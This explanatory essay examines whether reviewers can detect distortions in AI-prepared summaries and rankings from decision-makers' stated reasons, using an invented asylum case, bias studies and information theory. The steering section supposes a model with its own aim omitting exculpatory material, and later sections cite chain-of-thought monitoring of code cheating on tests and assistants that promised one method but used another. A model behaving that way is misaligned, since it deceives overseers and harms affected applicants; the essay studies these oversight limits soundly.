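# Can reviewing the stated reasons for an AI-assisted decision reveal distortions in the material the AI prepared?

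## What is being reviewed when someone reviews an AI-assisted decision?

An AI-assisted decision is one that a person makes, and answers for, after software has prepared some of the material. The software might condense a long interview into a page, search a body of policy, put a warning flag on an application, or rank a few hundred applications. The person then decides and usually writes down why. Someone else, such as a court or an internal quality team, may later check the result. Public bodies often call this arrangement "human in the loop", meaning that a person, not the software, makes the decision.

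AI use is already common in US federal agencies and courts. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, cites a federal inventory of 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them high-impact. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed 502 US federal judges and received 112 responses. More than 60 percent of respondents had used an AI tool in their judicial work, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). Legal research was the most common use, at 30 percent. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that 15.5 percent had used AI to review documents and 7.3 percent to summarise text or audio. These shares are rough because only 22 percent of the judges responded, and those interested in the tools may have been more likely to reply.

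### The chain from source file to reviewer

The reviewer comes at the end of a chain that starts with the source file, which is everything that anyone has submitted or collected in a case, before any software condenses or sorts it. In an asylum claim, this includes the interview transcript and the applicant's documents. Software processes the file to produce machine-assembled input, meaning a summary, search result, flag or ranking that a decision-maker, human or AI, uses. The decision-maker reads this input, perhaps alongside the file or in place of parts of it, and reaches a decision. The decision-maker then gives stated reasons, which explain the decision but may not be a true account of what led to it.

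Real cases involve more people than this. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion commissioned by the Open Rights Group, a British digital-rights organisation, describes four stages of a UK asylum claim: a screening interview, a long substantive interview, the decision, and an appeal if the claim is refused. The official who decides the claim need not be the one who interviewed the applicant. An interviewer would probably remember an applicant describing an assault, but an official who knows the applicant only from documents has no memory of the interview to check the summary against.

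Some software does triage, which means sorting whole cases by priority, risk or route before anyone decides them, rather than condensing a single case. Scottish Legal News reported in June 2026 that the Ministry of Justice would trial AI in the English Crown Court for tasks that include identifying cases ready for trial. Triage can leave a reviewer with nothing to read. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) models a hiring process in which an AI system scores the applicants and people then choose among those above a threshold. In the paper's account, the people exercise real judgment, but no human sees the applicants below the threshold. The hiring manager's explanation of the final choice will not cover those applicants, however careful it is.

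The same thing can happen to the reviewer. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, not only on the reviewers' competence. Its experiment covered one task and one model and did not observe reviewers at work, so it illustrates how the selection of outputs for review can go wrong but does not measure any harm.

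A one-page summary of a fifty-page transcript leaves out nearly everything, but most of these omissions are harmless. A distortion is a difference between the source file and the material the AI prepared from it that could change the decision, even if the material contains no false statement and nobody intended the difference. To call a difference a distortion, a reviewer has to know what was in the file, what reached the decision-maker, and roughly what the decision depends on.

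### An invented asylum case

Suppose a woman claims asylum in the UK and the transcript of her main interview runs to 50 pages. That length is realistic according to *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), in which the Home Office, the British interior ministry, reports on its own summarising tool. Early in the interview, she gives a date for her arrest that does not match the one she gave at screening. A few pages later, she explains that she had converted it wrongly from the calendar used at home. On page 31, she says the police held her for two nights and beat her on the second.

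The software's summary includes both dates and the words "detained briefly", but omits the explanation and the beating. The official, who did not conduct the interview, reads the summary closely, confirms in the transcript that the two dates conflict, and refuses the claim for lack of credibility. He believes the reasoning in his letter, and each step follows from the last. He writes that the applicant has given inconsistent dates for the central event in her account, which damages her credibility, and that her account of a brief detention does not show that she would be at risk if she returned.

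Both omissions count as distortions because they bear on what the official must legally decide. The Open Rights Group's lawyers explain that an official must first decide, on the balance of probabilities, whether the applicant has a characteristic, such as a religion or political opinion, that would cause her to fear persecution, and whether she does fear it. The official must then decide whether there is a reasonable likelihood of persecution on her return. The omitted explanation bears mainly on whether to believe her, and the omitted beating on what might happen to her if she returns. An official who had read all 50 pages carefully might still have refused her claim, but he would have needed different reasons, or at least had to say why the explanation and the beating did not change his mind.

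### What a reviewer can see

Reasons-only review means checking a decision by reading only the decision and its stated reasons, as a manager does when signing off refusal letters without opening the files. The manager in the invented case would see two conflicting dates, a brief detention and a refusal, and would have no sign that page 31 existed. People who monitor AI models are in much the same position when they read a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step text it writes before its answer, without reading the documents and tool outputs the model was given.

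Record review goes further, because the reviewer checks the decision and reasons against the preserved file. Courts do this when they ask whether an official acted lawfully and reasonably, and internal quality teams do it when they open the case papers. One question in the Home Office's quality checks is whether the official considered all the documents submitted, according to *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Norris, 2026). In the invented example, a reviewer who has the transcript can find the beating and ask why the refusal letter does not deal with it, but only if they read as far as page 31. A reviewer who uses an AI summary of the transcript to save time may have the same problem as the official.

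Much also depends on whether the record includes the machine-assembled input. CILA, a Canadian immigration lawyers' association, describes a case that raised the question of whether a court record was deficient because the department had not kept its software's spreadsheets. If the summary is missing from the invented file, a reviewer who finds the beating will probably conclude that the official was careless. That may be fair to him, but the tool will stay in use, and the next official will get a summary with the same kind of gap.

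An appeal differs from both of these in that the applicant can speak. She can tell the tribunal judge about the beating, and the judge may well believe her and reverse the refusal. But she cannot complain about the summary. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, notes that applicants may correct the interview record but never see the summary the tool makes from it. So an appeal can correct a decision without revealing the distortion behind it.

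Appeals also catch only errors that hurt the applicant. If the summary had left out a damaging admission, the official might have granted the claim, and the applicant would have had no reason to appeal. Internal teams have to find that sort of mistake. EIN's *Five reports by independent immigration inspector published* describes how, in August and September 2025, one such team, the Home Office's Chief Casework Team, sampled 47 decisions to grant asylum and checked whether they contained enough evidence.

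Input review means checking the material the machine prepared, either against the source file or by testing its effect on decisions. Comparing it with the file is simpler. A reviewer might find "detained briefly" in the summary where the transcript describes two nights in detention and a beating. Technical specialists did this kind of check in the Home Office's pilot, reading every summary before any official used it. To test the effect on decisions, a reviewer could give some officials the original summary and others a version with the missing passages restored, then compare how often each group refuses applications. This would show whether the omission affects decisions, even if every official denied that it did. Comparison with the file can't show this, because the official may have relied on the summary or may have read the whole transcript and disbelieved the applicant anyway.

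Caputo proposes a kind of input review for the whole system. Agencies would add to the administrative record a "Model and System Dossier" documenting the purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions of each AI system behind a decision. A judge might learn from the dossier that a tool often loses material from long interviews, but would still need this woman's summary and transcript to see that it left out her beating.

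### Accident and steering

The software may have left out the beating without anyone intending it. Language models can give too much weight to the beginning and end of a long text and miss what is in between, as the Open Rights Group's lawyers point out, and the beating was on page 31 of 50. But someone may also have intended the omission. A manager under pressure to refuse more claims could write a prompt, the standing instructions to the model, that tells it to put inconsistencies first and leave out anything that might excuse them. A supplier could train the model to do the same. A model that had acquired an aim of its own in training could even do this without instructions from anyone.

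The official receives the same page in every one of these stories. He reads the same words, forms the same doubts and writes the same letter, because he knows nothing of how the page came to be as it is. The cause of the omission can affect the letter only by way of the summary. In the notation of probability,

P(letter | summary, accident) = P(letter | summary, steering),

so that for any given summary the letter is no evidence at all for one explanation over the other. Questioning the official would not help either. He would give an honest account of his thinking, and the steering, if there was any, happened before he began to think.

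A reviewer who read several hundred refusal letters and found that none mentioned an injury might well suspect the tool, but the letters alone would not show whether someone had set it to leave out injuries or the model reliably lost the middle of transcripts. Telling these apart takes evidence such as the prompt, the log of who changed it, and the results of running the tool again on the same transcript. Some of this can be hard to get. The Home Office, for example, has not published the prompt for its summarising tool, an omission the Open Rights Group criticises in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*.

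### Two views of what review should cover

On one view, a decision's validity depends on its reasons and record, regardless of how the inputs were prepared. The Canadian Federal Court took this view in a 2023 immigration case. As Fasken's *Federal Court Affirms the Assistance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) summarizes it, the court held that an officer had made the decision and that the question was whether it was fair and reasonable, not whether AI had assisted.

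This view rests on more than judges' reluctance to examine software. Nobody can inspect an official's thinking, and officials relied on digests by clerks and junior colleagues long before language models. Caputo describes how American administrative law came to require reasons and records as workable substitutes for checking the substance of expert decisions, which generalist judges could seldom do. Review based on a record can also be demanding. English judges have held that asylum officials must "take everything material into account", a phrase the Open Rights Group's own lawyers quote. By that standard, the hypothetical refusal is vulnerable as soon as anyone points to page 31, and the court need not mention the summary. But if the full file does support a refusal, it is not obvious why a court should overturn it because of a bad summary.

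The opposing view is that sincere and coherent reasons can rest on a distorted picture. The Open Rights Group's lawyers write that the Home Office's tools "funnel, filter and regurgitate" facts that officials have a legal duty to consider. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, add that human sign-off on the final decision does not address this, since the human has already read text the tools generated. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues more generally that a person may remain responsible for a decision while the system shapes the judgment by redistributing attention and confidence. People may also fail to notice this effect. In the experiment behind *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them as more influential.

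People who hold this view can still value the official's reasons. They can accept that his letter faithfully reports the case as he saw it, and ask that someone also check the material he was given. Under the legal opinion's proposal, applicants would see the summary before the decision so that they or their advisers could correct it.

A gap in the summary may therefore do little damage if officials read the file for themselves, and Norris told Parliament that they must read all the evidence before deciding. The legal opinion expresses doubt that they do, because it is hard to see how the summaries would save any time if officials had to check each one against the whole transcript. This doubt is reasonable but unproven. Officials in the pilot described the summary as a refresher that oriented them in a case, and someone who already knows the outline may get through 50 pages faster without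 skipping any. But such reading can also be narrower, as it was for the official in the invented case, who opened the transcript to look for two dates.

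## How can a summary or a ranking change a decision without saying anything false?

In the hypothetical asylum case, the summary misled the official without saying anything untrue. The woman did give both dates, and some people would call two nights in custody brief. A summary can distort a file by leaving something out, shifting the tone, changing the order, dropping a qualification or inventing a detail. Only the last of these adds a false statement. A ranking can also change the outcome of a case without altering the file.

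### Omission

The omission of the beating mattered because the official took it as evidence that the applicant hadn't described one. This is a reasonable way to read a summary, since a colleague who condensed the interview would be unlikely to leave out a beating. How far the inference goes wrong depends on how often the tool omits such details and how often the official thinks it does.

Some invented figures give an idea of the size of the error. Suppose that 40 percent of applicants in some group describe a beating in custody, and the official believes that the tool leaves out such an account one time in 20. It never adds one. When a summary mentions no beating, he should put the chance that the applicant described one at

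P(described | not in summary) = (0.40 × 0.05) / (0.40 × 0.05 + 0.60) ≈ 0.03.

If the tool leaves out three such accounts in ten, the figure is (0.40 × 0.30) / (0.40 × 0.30 + 0.60) ≈ 0.17. Among 100 summaries that mention no beating, the official expects about three to come from applicants who described one, but about 17 would. His reasoning is sound, but he underestimates how often the tool omits these accounts, and he couldn't discover that from any single summary.

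Leaving out the calendar explanation did a different kind of damage, because it changed the meaning of what remained. The two dates looked like a contradiction, when the explanation would have shown that they were a slip the applicant had noticed and corrected.

### Changed tone

"Detained briefly" and "held for two nights" are about the same length, but an official would read the rest of the claim differently depending on which one appeared in the summary. Writing "chose to leave" where the applicant described running away would also change how the official read the claim.

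Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured how often language models change the tone of what they summarise. The models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each source text and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. On average, the two labels differed in 26.42 percent of cases.

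The rates varied widely around the average. Llama-3-8B changed the label on 14.5 percent of the reviews, and Qwen3-4B changed it on 45.9 percent of the interviews. The average was 21.86 percent in an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), and rose after the researchers added a Qwen and a Gemma model at a peer reviewer's request. Most of the six models were small, and all are weak by the standards of late 2026, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a current tool would change the label.

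Some of the 26 percent of changes are probably labeling errors. Alessa and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini's labels against the star ratings of 500 Amazon reviews and found that 92 percent matched. If its errors on a review and its summary were independent, at least one of the two labels would be wrong in about 15 percent of pairs (1 − 0.92²), which is as high as Llama-3-8B's total rate of change on reviews. The errors are unlikely to be independent, since a review that is hard to label will often have a summary that is hard to label in the same way, and matching errors cancel out.

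One of the paper's examples shows how a summary can shift the tone using only true statements. A customer's long review of a Samsung tablet alternates between praise and complaint. He likes the wallpapers and apps, finds the storage too small, has trouble with the connection, still enjoys the tablet most of the time, calls it light and attractive, and at the end says he is returning it. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary has one clause of praise, then covers the storage, connection, battery and return. Every item comes from the review, but the label changed from neutral for the review to negative for the summary. It is debatable whether this is a distortion, since the man did return the tablet and a reader who wanted his final opinion might prefer the summary.

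A peer reviewer of the paper raised this objection in general terms, arguing that summarising always involves choosing what to stress, and that without human summaries for comparison nobody can tell whether the models do it more than people would. The researchers conceded that they had not made the comparison, but replied that a summary of a review should keep the judgement of the review's writer. That reply is more convincing for reviews than for case files. An asylum interview has no overall verdict to preserve, and much of its content matters only because of the legal test the official must apply.

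The researchers also tested whether a change of tone affects what people do. They picked neutral or negative reviews whose summaries were positive. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people then read either the original reviews or the summaries, for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that readers of the summaries said they would buy the product 83.7 percent of the time, against 52.3 percent for readers of the originals. They would also pay 4.5 percent more. The university describes customers as "32% more likely" to buy, but that is roughly the gap in percentage points, and the relative increase is 60 percent.

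The effect is large, but less certain than the published statistics suggest. The chi-squared value of 78 implies that the analysis treated several hundred choices, perhaps ten per person, as independent. But some people say yes to most things, so one person's choices tend to be similar. That similarity alone is unlikely to explain a 31-point gap.

Shoppers who read AI summaries do not necessarily buy more overall. In the earlier version's results, only about 4 percent of review summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which occurred in 6 to 7 percent of summaries for three of the four models and 21 percent for the other, Phi-3-mini. If that change affects shoppers at all, it presumably makes them buy less.

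The experiment can at most suggest how summaries might affect officials. Its participants had nothing at stake, no legal test to apply and nobody to answer to, and those who saw a summary had no original to check it against. An official who must read the whole file should be harder to sway. Abeer Alessa, the lead author, told Live Science that shifts in framing could affect how people perceive a patient or a school applicant. This is plausible, but the participants were not judging people.

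### Order and emphasis

Suppose instead that the summary leaves out nothing important. It includes both dates, the calendar, the two nights and the beating, but it opens with "The applicant gave inconsistent dates for her arrest" and mentions the calendar and the beating in its last two lines. The official has begun to doubt her before he reads the explanation, and he may take it for an excuse.

Position can matter at two points. The model may give too much weight to some parts of the file, and the reader may give too much weight to whatever comes first. To study the model's side, Alessa and colleagues cut each source text into three equal parts and computed how similar each part was to the summary, using numerical representations of the meaning of each text. They counted a summary as over-weighting the opening if

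similarity to the opening > similarity to the middle + 0.05.

In the final paper, 10.12 percent of summaries met this condition.

The measure is rough. The researchers chose the threshold of 0.05 as a rule of thumb, and the calculation ignores the last third of the text. They also assumed that a good summary draws evenly on the whole source, telling their reviewers that all parts of an interview are "equally valid". The area chair, who oversaw the reviews, disagreed and pointed out that if this were true, there would be no point in summarising. An interview may well open with its main subject, in which case a good summary should resemble the opening more. The problem in the asylum case is that the summary barely covers page 31, which matters to the legal test, not that it favours the early pages, where the dates come up.

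Attempts to correct one kind of distortion sometimes made another worse. Alessa and colleagues tried 18 remedies, including a prompt that told the model not to neglect any part of the text or alter its sentiment. When Llama-3-8B summarised reviews with this prompt, changes of tone rose from 14.5 to 15.2 percent, and over-weighting of the opening rose from 7.0 to 22.9 percent. Making the model less likely to use negative words reduced changes of tone slightly, to 13.6 percent, but raised over-weighting of the opening to 18.4 percent. A department that told its supplier to fix the tone of its summaries could therefore end up with summaries that give too little weight to the middle of the file.

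*First Impressions*, a randomised experiment from September 2026, examines how summaries affect readers. Its 278 American participants imagined buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. For each product, they first saw the description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews themselves, and then the other. After each step they rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales. The researchers took Amazon's real summaries and reversed the judgements by hand, changing "easy to set up" to "hard to set up", for example, so that the positive and negative versions covered the same features. In half of the combinations, the summary contradicted the reviews.

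People's attitudes to the product moved towards the summary by 0.64 of a point on average. The shift was much larger when they read the summary before the reviews. The published regression coefficients imply that a negative summary moved attitudes by about 1.5 points when it came before the reviews and 0.6 when it came after them, while a positive summary moved them by about 0.3 and 0.15. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them before or after the summary.

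The rating scale may explain part of the difference between the effects of negative and positive summaries. If the product descriptions had already left people fairly favourable, their ratings had more room to fall than to rise. But that would not explain why a summary had more influence when people read it first. An official who reads a summary before the transcript is using the order that gives the summary the most influence.

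More reassuringly, the experiment also found that when the summary and the reviews disagreed, participants sided more with the reviews, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Reviews that conflicted with the summary changed people's attitude ratings about 77 percent of the time, compared with about 54 percent for conflicting summaries. So reading the source can undo much of a summary's effect. But the conflict was hard to miss in this experiment, because participants had four short reviews in front of them, all pointing the same way. It would be easier to miss in the asylum file, where the conflicting material is a single passage on page 31.

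### Lost qualifications

Suppose the applicant also said in her interview, "The police haven't come back to my parents' house, as far as I know, but I haven't been able to reach them since March." The summary reads, "Police have not returned to the family home." That may be true, but she did not claim to know it. An official assessing what would happen if she returned could give it a good deal of weight.

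Scientific papers often state limits on their conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested whether AI summaries keep those limits. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts and looked for conclusions broader than the originals supported. For example, a summary might present a finding about the patients in one trial as a finding about patients in general. Most models over-generalised even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Three of them, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, did so in 26 to 73 percent of cases.

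Unlike Alessa and colleagues, they had human summaries for comparison. The odds that a summary contained a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for the models as for human writers (95 percent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). They describe this in the abstract as "nearly five times more likely", but an odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities. If 20 percent of human summaries over-generalised, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 55 percent of the models' summaries did, a little under three times as many. That is still a big difference, and for this one kind of distortion it answers the objection that models may do no worse than people.

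Peters and Chin-Yee also found that newer models tended to do worse than earlier ones. The newest models they tested date from early 2025, so the trend may not have continued. It is still a reason not to assume that a more capable model will keep more of the qualifications. Fluent, confident prose tends to include fewer phrases like "as far as I know".

The study did not test interviews, so it is uncertain how far the result carries over to them. The limits on a scientific finding usually concern who took part and under what conditions, and a careful reader knows to look for them. In an interview, the qualification may be half a sentence in an answer to another question, so it seems easier to lose.

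### Invented detail

If the summary had included the false statement "She was released without injury", a reviewer could have checked it against the transcript and found the opposite. Checking for an omission is harder, because the reviewer must read through the transcript without knowing what to look for and judge whether each passage missing from the summary matters.

However, an invented sentence looks like any other to an official who has only the summary. It may also have no effect on the decision, as with a wrong street name. The phrase "detained briefly" was accurate, yet it contributed to the woman losing her case. Counting false statements is therefore a poor way to measure distortion, even if it is the easiest count to make.

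The 60 percent hallucination rate widely associated with the study by Alessa and colleagues comes from a separate test, not from summaries. In that test, models had to judge whether news reports were true, and the events in those reports had happened after the models' training ended. Live Science mistakenly describes the errors as answers to questions about the product reviews. A model that summarises a transcript is given the facts, so it would probably invent much less than a model that has to guess about events after its training.

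### What a ranking changes

Triage can affect a decision without changing the file. Suppose the software had compared the woman's two dates and flagged her claim as a credibility risk, instead of summarising her interview. The official would still receive her complete transcript and documents. But because of the flag, her case might go to a specialist team or to the back of a queue. The official might have two hours for it instead of 40 minutes, and he would open the file expecting to find something wrong. A reviewer who compared his copy of the file with the original would find no differences.

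Extra attention can help the applicant, since an official with two hours might reach page 31. The effect depends on what he thinks his task is. Most long interviews contain some mention of injuries and some contradictions, and he looks for injuries if the flag reads "possible torture victim" but for contradictions if it reads "credibility risk".

A ranking can also contain preferences that don't show in decisions on single cases. In *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026), five language models played a professor who receives emails from other researchers asking for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or a CV. In a pilot, the models considered one request at a time and approved them all, whatever country they came from, so anyone reviewing those decisions would have seen no preference for any country.

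The researchers then told the models to choose, some 300,000 times in total, between a requester from the Global North and one from the Global South who differed only in their country. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the requester from the Global South 86.8 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 80.5 percent and GPT-4o 74.8 percent. Two small models favoured the Global North. Llama 3.1 8B picked the requester from the Global South 30.2 percent of the time and Gemma 3n E2B 14.9 percent. The large models mostly favoured requesters from poorer countries and had little or no preference for the Global South when the two countries had equal incomes.

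The order of the names also mattered, and its effect on Llama was large. In the article scenario, Llama chose the requester from the Global South in 6.5 to 13.9 percent of cases when that person came second, and in 71.1 to 86.5 percent when that person came first, depending on whether the requesters were students, postdocs or professors. In a real queue, alphabetical order could have the same effect.

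This was a simulation with an artificial choice, and no government ran it. The prompts gave the models almost no information except the country, which probably made the country count for more than it would in a full application. Claude refused to choose in 3.3 percent of cases, typically on the ground that choosing by nationality would be discriminatory. Still, triage is more like the forced choice than the pilot, because a department that can examine only some of its cases closely has to put some ahead of others, even if it would treat each one well on its own. Because the models disagreed, a department that switched model suppliers could also reverse who comes first without changing its policy or any of its files.

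### Two British tools

The Home Office used a ranking of this kind for visa applications until August 2020. Its "streaming tool" graded each application green, amber or red for risk, partly on the basis of nationality. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a group that brings legal cases about technology, challenged the tool in court. They argued that applicants of certain nationalities faced closer scrutiny and more refusals, and that those refusals then helped to justify the grading. The Home Office did not accept these claims, and withdrew the tool before a court ruled on them.

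The department's IPIC tool, short for Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, recommends cases to immigration enforcement officials. Press reports in 2024, based on documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International, said that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but need not explain why they accept one. The rule may have a good motive, since managers will want to know where the tool goes wrong. But if it works as reported, disagreeing takes more effort than agreeing, which could add to any tendency to rely too much on automated output. Reviewers would also have explanations only for the cases in which officials departed from the tool, and none for those in which they followed it.

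### A thousand equal cases

An invented example shows how much routing alone can do. Imagine 1,000 visa applications of exactly equal strength. Each file contains five small inconsistencies, such as a bank balance that does not quite match a payslip, and an official who notices any one of them may reasonably refuse. A tool sends 300 of the applications for close scrutiny because of the applicants' nationality, and the other 700 get an ordinary reading. An ordinary reader has a 5 percent chance of noticing each inconsistency, and a close reader has a 20 percent chance. The chance of refusal is the chance of noticing at least one:

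- ordinary reading: 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23 percent, or about 158 refusals among 700 applications
- close scrutiny: 1 − 0.80⁵ ≈ 67 percent, or about 202 refusals among 300 applications

The applicants the tool picked out make up 30 percent of the total and receive 56 percent of the refusals. With an ordinary reading, about 68 of them would have been refused, so the routing accounts for about 134 refusals, though nobody could identify which ones. Every refusal letter cites a real inconsistency, and a reviewer who opens the file will find it there.

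The flag could produce almost the same numbers by making officials more suspicious, without making them read more. Suppose all the officials read closely and find an inconsistency in 67 percent of files, but those who see no flag excuse two in three of these inconsistencies as slips. They would refuse about 22 percent of applications, while officials who see a flag and excuse nothing would refuse 67 percent. No one could tell from the totals alone whether the flag had changed how long officials looked or how they judged what they found.

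The routing gave people with equally strong cases different results because of their nationality, whether or not the close readers were right to refuse applications over the real inconsistencies they found. If one small inconsistency justifies refusal, the office should have refused all 1,000 applications, and it wrongly granted about 540 of the 700 that got an ordinary reading. If it doesn't justify refusal, the office wrongly refused about 200 of the 300 that got a close reading.

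In practice, some cases are stronger than others, and a department with limited time has good reason to spend it where problems are more likely. But the results will seem to confirm the tool's choices. At the end of the year, the department finds that it refused 67 percent of the flagged applications and 23 percent of the others. It concludes that flagged applicants are three times as risky, although in this example the whole difference comes from how the officials read the files. If the department uses those figures to set next year's grades, it will closely scrutinize the same nationalities again.

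## What can a reviewer infer from the reasons alone?

Suppose a second woman claims asylum. She gives the same two dates for her arrest as the woman in the invented case, but she cannot explain the difference when the interviewer asks. The police held her for an afternoon and did not hurt her. The software's summary of her interview includes both dates and the words "detained briefly", and it matches the first woman's summary word for word. The summary is fair for the second woman, but it omits that the first woman explained the difference and was beaten.

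An official who reads only the summaries has no basis for treating the two women differently. He may be strict or lenient, and his wording may vary, but the beating can't affect what he writes because he doesn't know about it. So a manager who later reads the letter cannot tell whether it concerns the woman whom the police beat, however long the letter is or however carefully the manager reads it.

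In symbols, let F be the source file, S the summary and R the decision with its stated reasons. If the official reads only the summary, then

P(R | S, F) = P(R | S).

For two files f₁ and f₂ that both yield the summary s, every possible letter r is equally likely:

P(r | f₁) = P(r | s) = P(r | f₂).

The likelihood ratio, P(r | f₁) / P(r | f₂), is therefore 1. This ratio measures how far a piece of evidence should move someone between two hypotheses. Baeyens, Serrien and colleagues (2019), in *Questioning the "SPIN and SNOUT" rule in clinical testing*, explain that a ratio of 1 makes a medical test uninformative. They describe a test that comes close, the O'Brien test for a type of shoulder injury, where a positive result has a ratio of 1.03. If 26 percent of patients have the injury, a positive result raises the chance that a patient has it to about 27 percent.

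### The data processing inequality

Two long interviews will almost never produce identical summaries, and a model may summarise the same interview differently on a second run. The data processing inequality, a theorem about mutual information, extends the argument to these cases. Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures how much learning A reduces uncertainty about B. It is zero when A and B are independent.

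Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, a set of university lecture notes, proves the inequality in a few lines. Applied to the asylum case, it states that

I(F; R) ≤ I(F; S),

so the letter can carry no more information about the file than the summary does. The proof starts by splitting what the summary and letter jointly reveal about the file into two parts:

I(F; S, R) = I(F; S) + I(F; R | S).

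The last term is zero because, once the summary is fixed, the letter doesn't depend on the file. The summary and letter together therefore reveal exactly as much about the file as the summary alone. They also reveal at least as much as the letter alone, so the letter can't reveal more about the file than the summary does.

In the version of the theorem given in *Information theory in Lean* (Luccioli, 2025), processing data from two sources cannot make the sources easier to tell apart. If the summaries for applicants who describe a beating differ only slightly, as a group, from the summaries for those who don't, the two groups' letters can't differ more than their summaries do.

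Let D stand for whether the summary is distorted, which depends on both the file and the summary. The letter R depends only on the summary S, so the same proof gives I(D; R) ≤ I(D; S). A reviewer who has only the letters can therefore identify distorted summaries no better than someone guessing from the summaries alone. The letters may still contain some evidence, since distorted summaries might, for example, tend to be shorter or lead to more refusals.

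Some summaries lose nothing that matters. Tulsiani gives the example of tossing a coin many times to find out which of two known biases it has. The number of heads is as useful for this as the full sequence of tosses, and statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. An interview summary would be equally harmless if it kept everything relevant to the legal test. A statistician can prove in advance that the number of heads is enough, but someone has to read the transcript to find out whether the interview summary is.

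*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of chain with language models. One model condensed a long document for a particular question, and another answered the question from the condensed text. On a set of synthetic medical records, enlarging the first model from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters improved accuracy by 60 percent, while enlarging the second from 70 to 405 billion improved it by no more than 12 percent. In nearly two thirds of the first model's errors, the condensed text lacked the answer or some details needed for it. These models are old, and an official's summariser may run before anyone knows which question will matter. Still, the result fits the theorem, since even a much better second model can do little about information missing from the condensed text.

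### A ceiling, not a verdict

People who monitor AI models by reading their chain of thought face a similar limit. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) consider a monitor that tries to predict some property Y of a model's output, such as whether its code cheats on a test. If X is the prompt and Z the chain of thought, reading Z as well as X improves the best possible monitor's accuracy by at most √(2 I(Y; Z | X)). They also show that a chain of thought can be informative about the output without helping to detect Y. Similarly, the official's letter may fully explain his refusal and contain nothing about the beating.

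The inequality only limits readers to the information the text contains, which may be quite a lot. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, concludes that no reader, human or AI, could reliably tell from the text whether an AI assistant followed an instruction to open files one at a time or promised to and then processed them in a batch. Nine people who saw only the assistants' text, without the activity logs, judged 29 pairs of sessions. Their majority verdict was wrong for all 15 sessions in which the assistant had followed the instruction. But in Shin's own preliminary results, AI judges given the same text were right 40 to 53 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for guessing among the three possible answers. Getting none of 15 right is worse than guessing, so the human raters probably shared a leaning towards one of the wrong answers.

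Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the theorem also describes an ideal reader with unlimited computing power. Such a reader learns as much from an encrypted message as from the plain text, but decrypting it helps everyone else a great deal, which *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) describes as an increase in "usable information". A good summary may do the same for an official who has 40 minutes and a 50-page transcript. It adds nothing to the file, but he may end up knowing more about the case than if he had skimmed the transcript. A clear letter can also show a reviewer which pages to check. None of this helps with the two women, because no amount of computing power can distinguish two identical pages.

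### What breaks the argument

The argument assumes that the official reads only the summary. If he reads the transcript as far as page 31, the beating can influence his letter directly. Alsherif and Deen report that Home Office caseworkers don't have to verify the AI output against its source. This is compatible with the minister's statement that they must read all the evidence, since someone can read a transcript without comparing it with a summary. If the official reads only part of the transcript, the argument still applies to the rest. In the original case, he opened the transcript to check two dates, so his letter could reflect that passage directly, but the rest could influence it only through the summary.

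A reviewer can't easily tell from the letter how much of the evidence the official read. Officials who have read everything and officials who have skimmed may both write "I have considered all the evidence", and if they do so equally often, the sentence doesn't help the reviewer tell them apart. Canadian courts nonetheless give it some weight. The Federal Court of Appeal has quoted an older ruling, *Cepeda-Gutierrez*, which held that such a statement "will often suffice" to assure a court that all the evidence was considered, partly because officials may have heavy caseloads. The same ruling allows a court to infer that an official overlooked evidence the reasons don't mention, and the more important the evidence, the more readily a court may infer this.

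But a judge needs page 31 to notice that a letter omits it. The argument fails once the reviewer has the source file, because the inequality applies only "in the absence of additional information sources" (*Divergence, Entropy, Information*, 2017). Canada's Federal Court (2025) had the file when it reviewed an officer's refusal to grant a work permit to Avtar Singh, an Indian truck driver. The officer had written that Singh had significant family ties in Canada and none outside it, which doesn't look wrong on its own. According to the file, his mother and sister were in Canada, and his father, brother and grandfather were in India. The judge set the decision aside because nothing in the reasons showed that the officer had considered the relatives in India. The judgment doesn't mention software. If an AI summary had left those relatives out, comparing the reasons with the file would have revealed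 the same gap, but wouldn't have shown that the summary caused it.

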